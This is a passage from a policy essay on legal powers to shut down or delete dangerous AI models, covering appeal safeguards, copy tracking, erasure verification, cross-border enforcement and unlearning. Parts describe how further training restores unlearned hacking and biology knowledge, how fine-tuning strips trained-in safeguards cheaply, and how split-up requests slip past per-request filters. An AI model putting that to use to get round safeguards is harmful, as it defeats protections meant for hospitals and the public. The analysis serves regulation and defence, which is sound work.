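Critics also fear that a government would use the power against companies it dislikes. Noble and McSherry (2026), in *AI Regulation Should Be Rational, Not Retaliatory*, call the Trump administration's approach to AI safety "haphazard at best" and, at worst, unconstitutional. They cite the Pentagon's actions against Anthropic, which their digital rights group, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, opposed in a court brief. The article appeared six days after the Commerce Department's directive against Anthropic. No public evidence shows that the directive was retaliation, but outsiders cannot rule it out because the government did not publish its reasons.

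A law can also favour one group without any personal grudge. *Class, Conservation, and the Police Power in the American Gilded Age* (Meyer, 2022) traces the dispute in *Lawton* to restrictions that protected sport fishing by wealthy tourists against local people who fished with nets for a living. AI companies could similarly use safety complaints against their rivals. Virginia's cedar law allowed ten landowners to request an investigation of a neighbour's trees. The Court accepted this in *Miller* because the landowners could only make the request, while the state entomologist made the decision and a court could review it. Under the same arrangement, a company could report a rival's dangerous model but would have no say in the decision that followed.

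The threat of an order may be enough to make a company comply, and then no court reviews the evidence. Perez notes that in June 2026 OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, under protest, although its agreement with the government was voluntary. In 1906 Chicago's inspectors tried to make the company hand over the 47 barrels by stopping all business at the warehouse, which held about $2 million of goods on average. The Court said this seemed arbitrary and "wholly indefensible". An official who could threaten to delete a company's main product might get the company to change how the model answered political questions without the public ever knowing.

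Supporters can reply that the government already has this kind of leverage. In June it used export controls, without a published test for when a model is too dangerous. A statute that set out what officials had to prove, and to whom, might protect companies better than they are protected now. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but only through a statutory process that was, in words Perez quotes, "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". This is a good argument for a law on shutdowns but a weaker one for a law on deletion, because a deletion law would also give officials a threat they do not clearly have today.

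### The safeguards a deletion power would need

The most important safeguard is an automatic stay. A deletion order would have no effect until the developer had lost its appeals or let the deadline for them pass. Until then, the model would stay off and its weights would remain in guarded storage. In the previous section's example, where the model has a 27% chance of being dangerous and a 1% chance each year of getting out, six months of storage adds about $68 million of expected harm that deletion would have prevented. That is much less than the $700 million expected loss from deleting the model immediately.

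For the model that might cause a pandemic, the same delay would cost about $6.75 billion, far more than the model is worth. A statute could therefore let a judge end the stay early if the government showed that no available custodian could protect the weights, but it should not let any official end the stay alone.

The government should also have to show, by "clear and convincing evidence", that the model is dangerous and that neither a repair nor secure storage would be enough. American law already uses this standard for some especially serious civil decisions. Most civil cases require only that a claim be more likely true than not. If courts used that lower standard for deletion, nearly half of the models they destroyed could be harmless. A model that failed one test in the earlier example, and so had a 27% chance of being dangerous, would fall far short of the higher standard. One that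 failed two independent tests, and so had an 87% chance, might meet it on the question of danger. The higher standard would spare some dangerous models from deletion, but a court could still keep them shut down on weaker evidence.

A judge also needs technical evidence from people who work for neither side. Perez proposes giving supervising authorities and independent evaluators an enforceable right to see the evidence on which a stop depends. For deletion, that should include access to the model. The developer's experts should be able to repeat the government's tests, much as a food company can examine a sample of seized goods. Handing out copies of the weights would be reckless, so both sides would have to test the model in the same guarded facility. The judge should also hear from the model's customers. The Kill Switch Act would require a company to notify its users of an order but gives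 them no say in the decision.

Time limits are necessary because a long shutdown can ruin a company even if it eventually wins. As with orders detaining food, an agency's shutdown order could expire after 30 days unless the agency had applied to a court. The court could then extend the order for fixed periods, reviewing the evidence afresh each time. A judge would need the power to grant a short emergency extension so that a missed deadline did not put a model that can attack hospitals straight back on sale. If the government had not proved its case for deletion within a year, the deletion application could lapse, and any shutdown would continue only if its own evidence justified it.

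If a developer's model is deleted by mistake, the Treasury should pay for retraining and the income lost in the meantime, unless the government can prove that the model was dangerous. Officials might become too cautious about ordering deletions if a mistake could cost hundreds of millions of dollars, but this is less likely if the money does not come from their own agency's budget.

It is harder to say whether the public should pay a careful developer whose model really was dangerous. Full payment would insure companies against the risks of what they build. But governments often pay farmers for animals culled during an outbreak, partly so that farmers report disease early. Partial payment to developers who report a danger themselves could also encourage early reporting. The threat of deletion gives developers a reason to avoid testing their models, and partial payment would weaken it.

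## Carrying out a deletion order, and the copies it cannot reach

Once a developer has lost its appeals, it has to find the model's files, erase them and satisfy a court that none are left. Erasing known files is routine. Copies that nobody listed are harder to deal with, as are copies held by people the court has no authority over.

### Finding every copy

Suppose the hospital-hacking model has three trillion weights. *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) gives that size for a model that the Chinese company Moonshot launched in October. At two bytes each, the weights take up six terabytes. An H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, so each running copy needs at least 75 chips, and a company with millions of users runs many copies at once, often in several data centres. The company also has a master file, backups, checkpoints, compressed versions, and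 copies its researchers made for their own experiments. Cloud providers may store some of these. Customers licensed to run the model on their own machines have more copies.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) gives official guidance on erasing data in *Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025). The July draft, which NIST replaced with a final version in September 2025, assumes that an organisation already knows where its information is, and warns that otherwise it will probably lose control of some of it. *Unlearning at Scale* (2025), a paper on removing the effects of particular data from a model, gives a similar warning about its own method: deleting text from one store does not show that it has gone from backups, caches, checkpoints or other copies.

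Even a search that is very likely to find any given copy of a model can miss at least one when there are many copies. If there are 200 copies and the company has a 99% chance of finding each one, the chance that it finds them all is 0.99^200, or about 13%. With five copies, the chance is 95%. These figures assume that each copy is found or missed independently. In practice, a company with a good register of copies would find nearly all of them at once, while a company without one might miss a whole data centre. The register has to exist before the deletion order, so a court that shuts a model down could demand one on the first day, forbid new copies, and use the months of appeals to check it.

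### Which derivatives count

How much a deletion order covers depends on its wording. Moonshot's announcement on its product site, Kimi, describes Kimi K3.1 Pro as a version of an earlier model, Kimi K3, that received much more computing power in the final stages of training. An order that named only K3.1 Pro would leave K3 untouched, so Moonshot could repeat the later training. An order against K3 and everything derived from it would cover K3.1 Pro, but also every harmless product that other companies had built on K3.

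Descent from the unlawful model can help a court decide what to delete in a data case, but it is a poor guide in a danger case. A company that adapts the hospital model to detect fractures may have trained away its hacking ability, or may only have stopped the model from showing it. A workable rule might be to delete exact copies, late checkpoints and compressed versions without further inquiry, and to let the owner of an adapted model keep it if independent testers cannot bring the dangerous ability back. This would spare some innocent companies, but the court would have to trust the tests.

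The court also needs a way to recognise a derivative. Before the company erases the weights, an inspector can compute a hash, a short string calculated from a file's contents, and later use it to identify an exact copy. But the hash no longer matches if even one weight changes, and compression changes nearly all the weights. Perez notes that further training can also make a derivative hard to recognise. An inspector could compare the two sets of weights statistically, but that requires keeping the original, which the order forbids. Storing a few thousand of the original model's answers to compare with those of a suspected derivative would help, although a model may give similar answers because it learned from similar data.

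### Erasing the files

The NIST draft distinguishes three methods, called clear, purge and destroy. Clearing usually means overwriting every part of a drive that the user can address, which defeats simple attempts at recovery. Purging makes recovery infeasible even in an advanced laboratory but may leave the drive usable. Destroying ruins the drive as well, for example by melting or burning it. Some organisations used to overwrite hard drives as many as 39 times, but Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against this because it adds very little protection. Overwriting can miss data on flash drives, which have spare cells that ordinary commands cannot reach. Clearing would not be enough for a model that a foreign intelligence service might want.

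A company that rents cloud storage cannot melt the drives, because they belong to the provider and may hold other customers' files. Its only practical option may be cryptographic erasure, which means encrypting the weights before storing them and destroying the key when they have to be deleted. The encrypted file remains, but nobody can read it. Destroying the key typically takes a fraction of a second, however large the file.

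Cryptographic erasure fails if anyone stored the weights unencrypted first, or if a copy of the key survives in a backup. NIST's notice of the final version lists new advice on when keys managed outside the device are acceptable, and refers readers to an engineering standard, IEEE 2883, for most other techniques. A company that uses cryptographic erasure to carry out a deletion order no longer has to track down every encrypted backup, but it has to account for every copy of a key that might be 32 bytes long. An employee could write the key on a piece of paper, which is easier to smuggle out of a building than six terabytes of data. The key would be useless without the encrypted file, but a cloud provider may still have a copy of that file.

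### Proving that nothing is left

An inspector can confirm that a drive is destroyed by watching a technician put it into a furnace, but proving that no copy remains requires evidence about every other drive that might hold the weights. *Proving Erasure* (2019) states that a server holding ordinary, non-quantum data cannot prove that it kept no secret backup, because copying is undetectable. Copying the hospital model would take 80 minutes over a connection of ten gigabits a second.

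According to *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency checks that a country's nuclear declarations are both correct and complete. The same terms can be applied to a deletion report, which is correct if the company erased the copies it listed and complete if there were no others. Most available methods are much better at checking that a report is correct than that it is complete.

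The FTC has relied on sworn statements to confirm deletion, and Perez identifies verification as the central difficulty with its orders against Everalbum and Rite Aid. These statements have some value because the person who signs one risks prosecution, and a colleague who knows of another copy can report the signer. But even an honest executive can swear only to the deletion of copies they know about. Perez adds that an agency may learn to check compliance through continuing supervision, while a court that issues a single order may lack the access or expertise to do so.

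**Audits.** Inspectors can search storage records, question engineers and examine machines. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates on-site inspection as usable now, but labour-intensive and unable to provide continuous monitoring. The most demanding audits, designed to catch a company that is actively deceiving inspectors, are not yet feasible. Legal powers to inspect can also go unused. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows inspections at short notice, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* reports that nobody has carried one out.

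*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require chips to be switched off when inspectors cannot get enough assurance, with continued checks that they stay off. This works for chips because they cannot train or run anything without power, but a drive still holds the weights when it is switched off.

**Copy logs.** *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that would keep a nearly complete record of what leaves a data centre. It would tap every cable between the data centre and the outside world, compute a hash of each piece of traffic and send only the hashes to an auditor. The auditor could later pick a sample of hashes and require the company to produce the matching data. A separate secure facility would examine that data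 without showing it to the auditor. If the company has misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks have a 96% chance of catching at least one false record.

This is still a design, though Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few months. It depends on guards at the door, because an employee could carry a drive past the taps. It does not cover data centres that the company never declared, or anything that happened before installation. It also complicates deletion, because the company has to store the data behind the hashes for as long as it may need to prove compliance, and some of that data could be the weights. An auditor would therefore have to finish checking the log before the company erased anything.

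Proofs of erasure work by filling a device's memory. *Secure Memory Erasure in the Presence of Man-in-the-Middle Attackers* (2019) explains that a verifier sends enough random data to occupy the whole memory, then asks for the result of a calculation on that data. If a ten-terabyte drive must hold ten terabytes of random data to answer correctly, it has no room left for the model.

A company can cheat by letting a second machine hold the random data and do the calculation, so most designs assume that the device is cut off from outside help during the test. In *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements*, Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues (2024) proved that the device need not be cut off if its connection to the helper is relatively slow. *Empirical Evaluation of Memory-Erasure Protocols* (2025) compares protocols including one that erases the full memory and has a formal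 security proof, and another that needs less computation but erases only a small fraction of the memory. Even a perfect proof covers only one device, so the company could copy the weights to another drive beforehand and still pass the test.

| Method | What it can show | What it cannot show | Available now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sworn statement | That a named person accepts legal responsibility for the report | Copies the signer does not know about, or is willing to lie about | Yes |
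| Audit | That listed copies are gone and the company's records are consistent | Copies outside the places inspected | Yes, except for the most demanding kind |
| Copy log | Whether the data that left a monitored building matches what the company declared | Transfers before installation, drives carried out by hand, undeclared sites | No, only as a design |
| Proof of erasure | That a particular device no longer has room for the weights | Copies on any other device | Researchers have built and tested protocols |
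| Watching a drive's destruction | That the drive is gone | Copies on any other drive | Yes |

Combining these methods helps, because a company that keeps a secret copy would then have to deceive several people at once. An audit can check the list behind a sworn statement, and a log can show whether an auditor should look for a second site. No combination can prove that no copy exists, though, so no developer could comply with a statute that required such proof.

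Whether anyone can run a hidden copy may matter more than whether one exists, since an unused file does no harm. Running a large model takes chips, which are easier to find than files. This may be why research on checking AI agreements deals mostly with hardware. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), for example, covers how to establish where chips are and whether known chips are being used for a large training run.

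In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) conclude that as sites get smaller, finding hidden chips is the first part of such methods to fail. They cite Epoch AI, which identified the owners of 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips but located the buildings for only 15% of the total. Epoch AI searched only for large sites, so a government could do better. Satellites reliably detect sites that draw more than ten megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, but the hospital model needs only 75 to run. A government could probably stop a hidden copy from serving millions of people, but not from serving one criminal group.

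### Published, stolen and foreign copies

The company may not hold all the copies, though everything so far has assumed that it does. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) points out that a developer's own shutdown can fail because copies are already running on infrastructure the developer does not control. A court can reach a licensee's copy by naming the licensee in the order, provided that the licensee is within the court's jurisdiction and the developer's records identify it.

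Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on November 4, 2026, so other people's downloads would survive even if Moonshot destroyed every copy it owned. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes sharing weights as irreversible. Platforms such as GitHub and Hugging Face can take a model down, which the report considers a significant barrier to many casual malicious users.

Takedowns of dangerous model weights could follow the TAKE IT DOWN Act, a US law of May 2025 that Perez discusses. The Act gives online platforms 48 hours to remove intimate images published without consent after the person shown asks, and requires reasonable efforts to remove known identical copies. A similar duty for weights would be easy to apply to exact copies, because a platform can compare hashes automatically, but someone could evade it just by altering a few weights before uploading the file again.

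National borders make this harder. An American court could order an American platform to remove K3.1 Pro, but would have trouble enforcing an order against Moonshot in Beijing or a Chinese download site. Perez contrasts two rulings on whether courts can make such orders apply worldwide. In *Equustek* (2017), the Supreme Court of Canada upheld an order that made Google remove certain search results everywhere. In *Google v. CNIL* (2019), the EU's Court of Justice held that European privacy law did not require Google to remove links worldwide. Perez treats the difference as an unsolved problem for AI governance.

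Even if every court followed *Equustek*, a deletion order would bind only a company with something to lose in the country that issued it. Google could not ignore a Canadian court's order without risking its business in Canada, but a download site with no staff, property or customers in the United States could ignore an American order indefinitely. A deletion order's practical reach is therefore likely to depend more on trade and diplomacy than on its wording. If the American and Chinese governments agreed that a model was too dangerous, each could act against the companies in its own territory, and most of the jurisdictional problem would disappear.

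Thieves are out of reach simply because nobody knows who they are. Courts can still make orders against unknown people. In *AMP v. Persons Unknown*, a case Perez describes, the English High Court prohibited unidentified defendants from spreading intimate images taken from a woman's lost phone. Such an order is useful against a website that receives the stolen material and can be told to stop, but it has no effect on someone who keeps the file private and uses it to attack hospitals.

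A theft before the order also weakens the main argument for deletion, which is that destroying the weights protects the public from a later thief. Once someone has stolen a copy, deletion mostly harms defenders, because researchers can no longer study the model to work out which hospital systems the thief can enter with it. If a developer has good reason to think this has happened, a court should probably lean towards secure storage, unless it also fears that others will steal the weights.

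### Models that learned from the deleted one

Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, passes on some of the old model's abilities without copying its weights, so there is no copied file for an inspector to find. If Anthropic took its accusation against MiniMax to court, a judge might order MiniMax to delete a model because the company had taken the answers of Anthropic's model unlawfully. But the judge would then have to decide how much of MiniMax's model came from those answers, as in the data cases.

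People disagree about how far distillation can take a rival. The Chinese columnist 佘 (2026) recounts the argument in *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*. American companies had tightened their defences against distillation, and for two months Chinese developers released little of note. Critics took this as a sign that those developers had depended on copying. Moonshot had replied that K3's gains came from its own innovations in the model's design. The columnist adds that K3.1 Pro improved on K3 with the new defences in place, and argues that distillation can help a follower catch up but cannot put it in the lead.

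The improvement is decent evidence that Moonshot does not rely entirely on distillation. Distillation may still have contributed, because a model could keep what it learned from a rival's answers before the defences improved. This matters for a deletion order even if distillation only helps other models catch up. If the hospital model's answers include thousands of successful break-ins, another model could learn from them even if it never leads the field.

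Shutting down a model stops rivals from collecting more of its answers to train their own models, just as deleting it would. Neither can recall answers already collected. Deleting the weights therefore adds almost no protection against distillation beyond what a shutdown provides, unless someone inside the company might use the stored model to generate more training data.

### Training the model again

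The developer can also rebuild the model from the data and code it still has, though a court could order it to destroy those too. Perez mentions a 2022 judgment, agreed between the data company hiQ and LinkedIn, that required hiQ to destroy its source code and the data it had collected. But even after such an order, the engineers would still know how to build the model.

A ban on retraining looks easier to enforce than a search for hidden copies, because training takes far more computing power than storage or use. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 was 246 million chip-hours. At a hidden site with 10,000 H100s, around the size that satellites can reliably detect, the same run would take

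246,000,000 / 10,000 = 24,600 hours,

or about 2.8 years. A site that small would not produce a frontier model before it was out of date. With 200,000 chips the run would take 51 days, but a data centre of that size is hard to hide, so the government would mainly need to know what the developer was doing in the centres everybody knew about.

Compliance is hard to check because a company may train dozens of lawful models in the same building, and an inspector has to tell them apart from the forbidden one. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) catalogues 28 ways to check whether developers are obeying limits on research, including whistleblowers, search warrants and reviews of training code, though some of the 28 are not ready for use. Scher has an international halt to advanced AI in mind. A court order against one company is easier to check in some respects, since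 the company is known and the judge can question its staff under oath.

A deeper problem is deciding what the order should forbid. The hospital model can break into computers because it is very good at understanding and writing software, and the developer's next model will probably be better at both. An order not to recreate "the same model" would be easy to obey and nearly useless, but an order not to train any model with the same hacking ability might stop the company from competing at all. A narrower condition would let the company train successors but require independent tests before anyone outside a small team could use them. This condition regulates the next model, so it would be just as useful if the old weights were stored securely instead of deleted.

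Somebody who wants K3.1 Pro's abilities could also start from K3, whose weights are already public, rather than repeat all of Moonshot's training. A hidden site too small to train a model from scratch might be large enough for the later stages. The chip-hour calculation therefore understates what a small group could do once a strong base model is public.

### How much time deletion buys

If others will soon have an equally capable model, deletion only delays access to its capabilities. The length of the delay depends on how far behind they are, and there are several recent estimates of this gap for open-weight models.

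*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how many days before a model's weights became public a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on a general index of ability. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights, having matched Claude Fable 5.1, which came out around September 1. On December 3, K3.1 Pro was still the best open-weight model, and a closed model had first reached its level 93 days earlier. The leading American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind.

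Other estimates of open models' lag are longer. Epoch AI used its own index to find an average lag of four months since January 2026, although the index lists models only up to about May. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts the gap at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The private figure may be the better guide, since developers cannot train for questions they have never seen. *Blueprint for an AI-Enabled Particle Theory Community* (2026), written for physicists choosing between models, gives a common rule of thumb of six months to a year.

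Suppose a government had found Fable 5.1 dangerous and deleted it on the day of its release, although nobody proposed this. Anyone who wanted to run a model of roughly that ability on their own machines would have had to wait until November 4, a delay of 64 days. If the model had stayed on sale during a 30-day hearing, the delay would have been 34 days. Deletion after November 4 would have caused no delay. People willing to use a hosted service would have waited only until October 23, when Moonshot put K3.1 Pro online, though a hosted service can at least refuse dangerous requests.

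In general, if G is the time between the model's release and the arrival of an uncontrolled equal, and D is the time from release until the government acts, the delay is

time bought = G − D,

or zero if D is larger than G. The calculation assumes that the government gets every copy. It also credits deletion with a delay that a shutdown on the same day would have produced. The extra protection that deletion gives, against theft or restart, matters mainly until somebody else publishes an equal.

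This changes the worked comparison from the section on proportionality, which assumed a 1% chance each year that a stored copy would get out. That risk accumulated until deletion became the better choice. If an equally dangerous model will be free to download in three months, only the risk during those three months counts. With the earlier illustrative figures (a 27% chance that the danger is real, a $100 billion harm, and deletion removing half the risk), the benefits are as follows.

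| Estimate of the lag | Length | Chance of escape in that time | Expected harm that deletion prevents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro when its weights came out | 64 days | 0.18% | $24 million |
| Raschka, K3.1 Pro on December 3 | 93 days | 0.25% | $34 million |
| Epoch AI, average | 4 months | 0.33% | $45 million |
| Raschka, Amazon Ergo | 177 days | 0.48% | $65 million |
| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | 10 months | 0.83% | $113 million |

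All of these are far below the $700 million expected loss from deletion in the same example. That loss would also shrink, because a model is worth less to its owner once others give away something similar, but it would have to fall by more than four fifths for deletion to be worthwhile even in the last row. For the model that might cause a pandemic, with a harm of $10 trillion, a 93-day lag still gives a benefit of about $3.4 billion, so a short delay can justify deletion if the harm is large enough.

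The real delay could be longer. A general index measures average ability, so an open-weight model might match Fable 5.1 at ordinary programming but trail it by much more at hacking hospitals. Raschka's figures also cover only levels that open models have already reached. K3.1 Pro scored 337 on the index, while the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368, and nobody knows when an open model will reach 368. If a government applied the same rule to every developer, including those that publish their weights, the delay would be longer still.

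The delay could also be shorter than the estimates imply, because they cover only open-weight models. A rival's closed model may have the same ability on the day of the order, as Anthropic said of several models when the government suspended Fable 5. Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached a given score earlier with private models, so rivals may be closer than the public record suggests.

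The value of a delay depends on what people do with the time. If a fifth of the hospitals that are still vulnerable repair their systems each month, about half remain exposed after three months and 11% after ten. A ten-month delay would then permanently prevent most of the harm. If the hospitals do nothing, the attacks come later. A government that deletes or shuts down a model to gain time therefore also needs to tell the hospitals what to fix, and it may need the model to identify those fixes.

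### Before and after release

Supporters of deletion reasonably argue that it can save lives even if some copies survive. Laws against explosives do not stop every bomber, but they stop people who would have tried if the materials were on sale. The hospital model was dangerous partly because amateurs could use it. Removing it from the main platforms would deter some of them, even if a foreign intelligence service kept a copy.

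The size of the largest models also makes enforcement easier. Few people own the 75 H100s needed to run a model like K3.1 Pro, so most who download it need a hosting company to run it for them. A court could order the hosting companies within its reach to stop running it. Perez describes this approach in *Google Spain*, the 2014 case in which the EU's Court of Justice made search engines remove certain links about individuals but left the original pages alone. Acting against a few companies that control access is much easier than pursuing everyone with a copy. This approach would work less well as people compressed the model to fit cheaper machines, and it would never have much effect on a group that owned its own chips.

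However, this reply supports acting against a published model but only weakly supports deleting it, because every measure it describes is a restriction on access. Platforms and hosting companies could stop supplying K3.1 Pro without Moonshot destroying its own copy, and once the weights are public, destroying that copy protects hardly anyone.

The argument for deletion is much stronger when only a few copies exist. If the hospital model has just finished training and is stored in five known places, the earlier calculation gives a 95% chance that a careful search would find every copy. No customer has licensed the model, no rival has collected its answers, and nobody outside the company depends on it. A year later, the same order might cover hundreds of copies in a dozen countries. An authority that expects to use a deletion power therefore has to test models before their release and be able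 to stop a release while it considers the results.

Moonshot announced K3.1 Pro on October 23 and published the weights twelve days later. No government could have tested the model, held a fair hearing and decided an appeal in that time, but a court with jurisdiction over Moonshot could have ordered the company to wait. Moonshot would have lost some sales and goodwill, but every other option would have stayed open. The delay would not have solved the whole problem, because the weights of K3, from which Moonshot made K3.1 Pro, were already public.

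## Lesser measures and reasons to keep the weights

A court that orders a developer to withhold a model must still decide what should happen to the weights. Before ordering their destruction, it would have to explain why the developer could not remove the dangerous ability, keep the model in limited use, or store the weights securely. The explanation depends on which risk concerns the court most, because a measure that prevents careless use by customers may not prevent theft of the weights.

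### Removing data from a trained model

Since about 2016, researchers and policymakers have looked to machine unlearning as a way to honour deletion requests under European privacy law without discarding a whole model. Achille, Kearns and colleagues compare the main methods in *AI Model Disgorgement* (2023). They worked for Amazon's cloud business, which would benefit from alternatives to deletion, but they are candid about how badly some alternatives work.

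The simplest method that is certain to work is to retrain the model from scratch without the data in question. Retraining is expensive, and Achille and colleagues add that the new model will generally not fit into the systems people built around the old one. Even retraining on the same data can produce a model that behaves differently enough to disrupt those systems.

Developers can reduce the work of later retraining by splitting the training data into parts, called shards, training a smaller model on each, and combining the models' answers. To remove a document, they retrain only the model trained on it. In image-recognition tests that Achille and colleagues reproduce, removing an example this way took as little as 0.3% of the work of full retraining, but the combined models made more mistakes than a single model trained on all the data.

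How much retraining this avoids depends on how the unlawful data was distributed among the shards. Suppose the bird-identification firm from the first section had divided its ten million pictures at random into 20 shards. Each shard would contain about 100 of the 2,000 private photographs, so the firm would have to retrain all 20 models. If it had put all the private photographs into one shard, it could have retrained one model and kept the other 19. But it could have done this only if it had suspected those photographs before training, and then it should probably have left them out. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) also point out in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* that a developer cannot convert a finished model to this design.

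Approximate methods start from the finished model. Some estimate how much each training example influenced the weights and then adjust the weights to cancel that influence. Achille and colleagues report that these estimates break down in large networks, and that the methods can at best offer a probability that the influence is gone. Most methods for language models instead train the model further so that it stops giving the unwanted answers.

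Another approach, differential privacy, avoids the need to remove anything. The developer adds random noise during training so that any small part of the data has at most a negligible effect on the model. When Achille and colleagues wrote, nobody had tested this on models with hundreds of billions of weights. Differential privacy would also do little about the hospital-hacking model, which presumably learned to break into computers from a vast number of documents about software.

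### Why an ability is harder to remove than a document

Bogen and colleagues, a large group of computer scientists and lawyers, distinguish removing data from suppressing outputs and argue that neither guarantees the other. One of their examples is CommonCanvas, an image generator trained only on openly licensed pictures. It can still draw something very like Mickey Mouse because some of those pictures are personal photographs that include him.

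The same problem is worse for dangerous abilities. Bogen and colleagues observe that a model could work out the formulas of toxic molecules from an ordinary high school chemistry course, and few people would want a model that knew no chemistry. The hospital model similarly needs to read code, notice mistakes and understand how networks fit together, all of which a programmer wants it to do. If its developer removed only the documents about hacking, the model could still reason from a hacking manual that a user pasted into the prompt.

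Bogen and colleagues therefore warn policymakers against expecting a model that can do "everything but X". They suggest that judges ask whether a developer took reasonable steps, and tolerate some imperfect results. That standard is sensible for copyright or privacy, where an occasional failure does limited harm. It is much less suitable for a model that could shut down hospitals, because one failure might be enough to cause that harm.

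Unlearning also faces a legal objection in data cases. Utsunomiya and colleagues argue that even perfect unlearning would leave the developer liable for the original copying, just as a thief who returns stolen goods has still committed theft. But a court chooses the remedy separately from liability, and Utsunomiya and colleagues accept that returning the goods may reduce the thief's punishment.

In *Forget Me Not?*, Hutson, Whitney and Conrad (2026) propose matching the remedy to the harm, with targeted unlearning for lesser violations and deletion of the whole model for serious ones. They regard unlearning as a partial technical fix and worry that regulators might accept it in place of real accountability.

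### Whether removed knowledge comes back

Researchers test unlearning by training the model a little more and checking whether the missing knowledge returns. If it returns quickly, the method probably hid the knowledge without removing it. Most recent results are discouraging.

*BLADE* (2026) introduces an unlearning method and tests it on models with one billion and three billion weights, using facts about invented authors. On the larger model and the smallest set of facts, the method scored 0.970 out of 1 on a combined measure of forgetting and retained ability, against 0.828 for the next best. When the researchers then trained the models on the forgotten facts for a single pass, both leading methods did worse. This is a harsh test, because someone who already has the facts has little need to recover them from a model.

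More worryingly, a company could accidentally undo its own unlearning through a routine update that trains the model on unrelated data. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes experiments in which models tended to recover supposedly unlearned material after further training on harmless data that contained none of it. The paper attributes this largely to syntax, so harmless sentences with a similar structure to the forgotten ones may be enough to bring them back.

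*Beyond Forgetting* (2026) is closer to the hospital case because it deals with hazardous knowledge about biology and hacking. It measures this knowledge with multiple-choice questions. In one set of results, the original model answered 43.3% correctly, while four versions produced by one unlearning method scored between 25.3% and 27.2%, about what guessing among four options would give. Further training on a small number of relevant examples fully restored the knowledge. Attacks that used biology material also restored knowledge of hacking. Training on irrelevant examples did not restore the knowledge, which seems to conflict with *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, but those examples may not have resembled the forgotten material closely enough.

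Some evidence suggests, however, that unlearning may last when the target is a set of separate facts, such as who appears in which photograph. *Robust MLLM Unlearning via Visual Knowledge Distillation* (2025) tests a method for making a model forget what it knows about particular images. After the researchers retrained the model on 20% of the forgotten data, its accuracy on questions about that data rose only from 29.3% to 30.6%. Recovery increased gradually with more data. An ability that draws on everything the model knows about software is much harder to unlearn.

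None of this directly measures how a frontier model's hacking ability would respond. The largest model in the *BLADE* tests was about a thousandth the size of Kimi K3.1 Pro, and answering multiple-choice questions about hacking is very different from breaking into a network. Still, relying on unlearning against somebody who has the weights would be unwise. In the September 2023 first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary set of rules for handling dangerous models, Anthropic assumed that further training could almost certainly remove a model's trained-in safeguards for less than 1% of the cost of training it. For a model as expensive as Grok 4, that would be at most $4.9 million.

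Customers who can only send questions to a hosted model cannot retrain it, unless the company sells retraining as a service. So unlearning is most useful against ordinary misuse and least useful against theft, the danger that gives a government its best reason to delete the model.

### Leaving dangerous material out of the training

A developer can also keep dangerous material out of the training data, so there is less to remove later. Moonshot tried this with Kimi K3.1 Pro. On the company's own hacking test, a version trained with the material solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the release version, trained without it, solved 81%, according to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026).

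In the test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), the model received the source code of a program such as the Linux kernel, the compiled program, and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. It had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing, with the usual protections switched on. Moonshot had traced the model's skill at this to security material in its general training data and to security exercises in reinforcement learning, a later stage in which a model practises tasks and learns from its scores. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary programming tasks.

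The earlier K3 had solved 33.3% of the tasks, so K3.1 Pro kept more than four fifths of the improvement despite the cuts. On a more generous reading, the cuts doubled the failure rate, from 9.5% to 19%. That would slow somebody who needed to exploit one particular flaw, but an attacker who can choose among many hospitals can move on to the next.

Moonshot made the cuts only in the later stages of training, so this did not fully test the idea. A developer that filtered its data from the beginning might produce a model that is worse at hacking. But Maier's account suggests that filtering has a limit, since nobody had set out to teach the model to hack, and it learned the skill through broad training in programming. Filtering also can't help with a model that already exists, and once the weights are public, anyone can train the model on the missing material.

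Moonshot defended the release by saying that K3.1 Pro was still less capable than closed models that had been available for at least three months, and that open models help defenders check old software. Both points have some merit. They concern how much K3.1 Pro adds to what attackers can already do, which is a better question for a regulator than whether its score fell.

### Restricting functions and users

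A developer can control access to a dangerous ability even if it stays in the weights. Anthropic's *Updates to our Usage Policy and cyber safeguards for cryptanalysis* describes a narrow restriction meant to stop its models from finding new or improved ways to break widely used cryptography. Other customers would hardly notice it. A developer can also limit who can use the model. Anthropic's 2023 policy gave the example of a model whose knowledge of biology is both dangerous and useful for cancer research, which the company might offer only to a small group of vetted researchers.

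For the hospital model, these two measures could work together. The public would get a version that refuses hacking requests, while security teams at hospitals would get one that finds flaws in their own systems. This would preserve most of the value that deletion would destroy.

Jailbreaks are the familiar weakness of such an arrangement, as the Fable 5 episode showed. Bogen and colleagues describe another that is harder to fix. Someone who has most of a dangerous recipe may need only one more detail, and a request for that detail can look harmless, so a filter that examines one request at a time would have no reason to block it. Criminals could also steal a vetted user's password.

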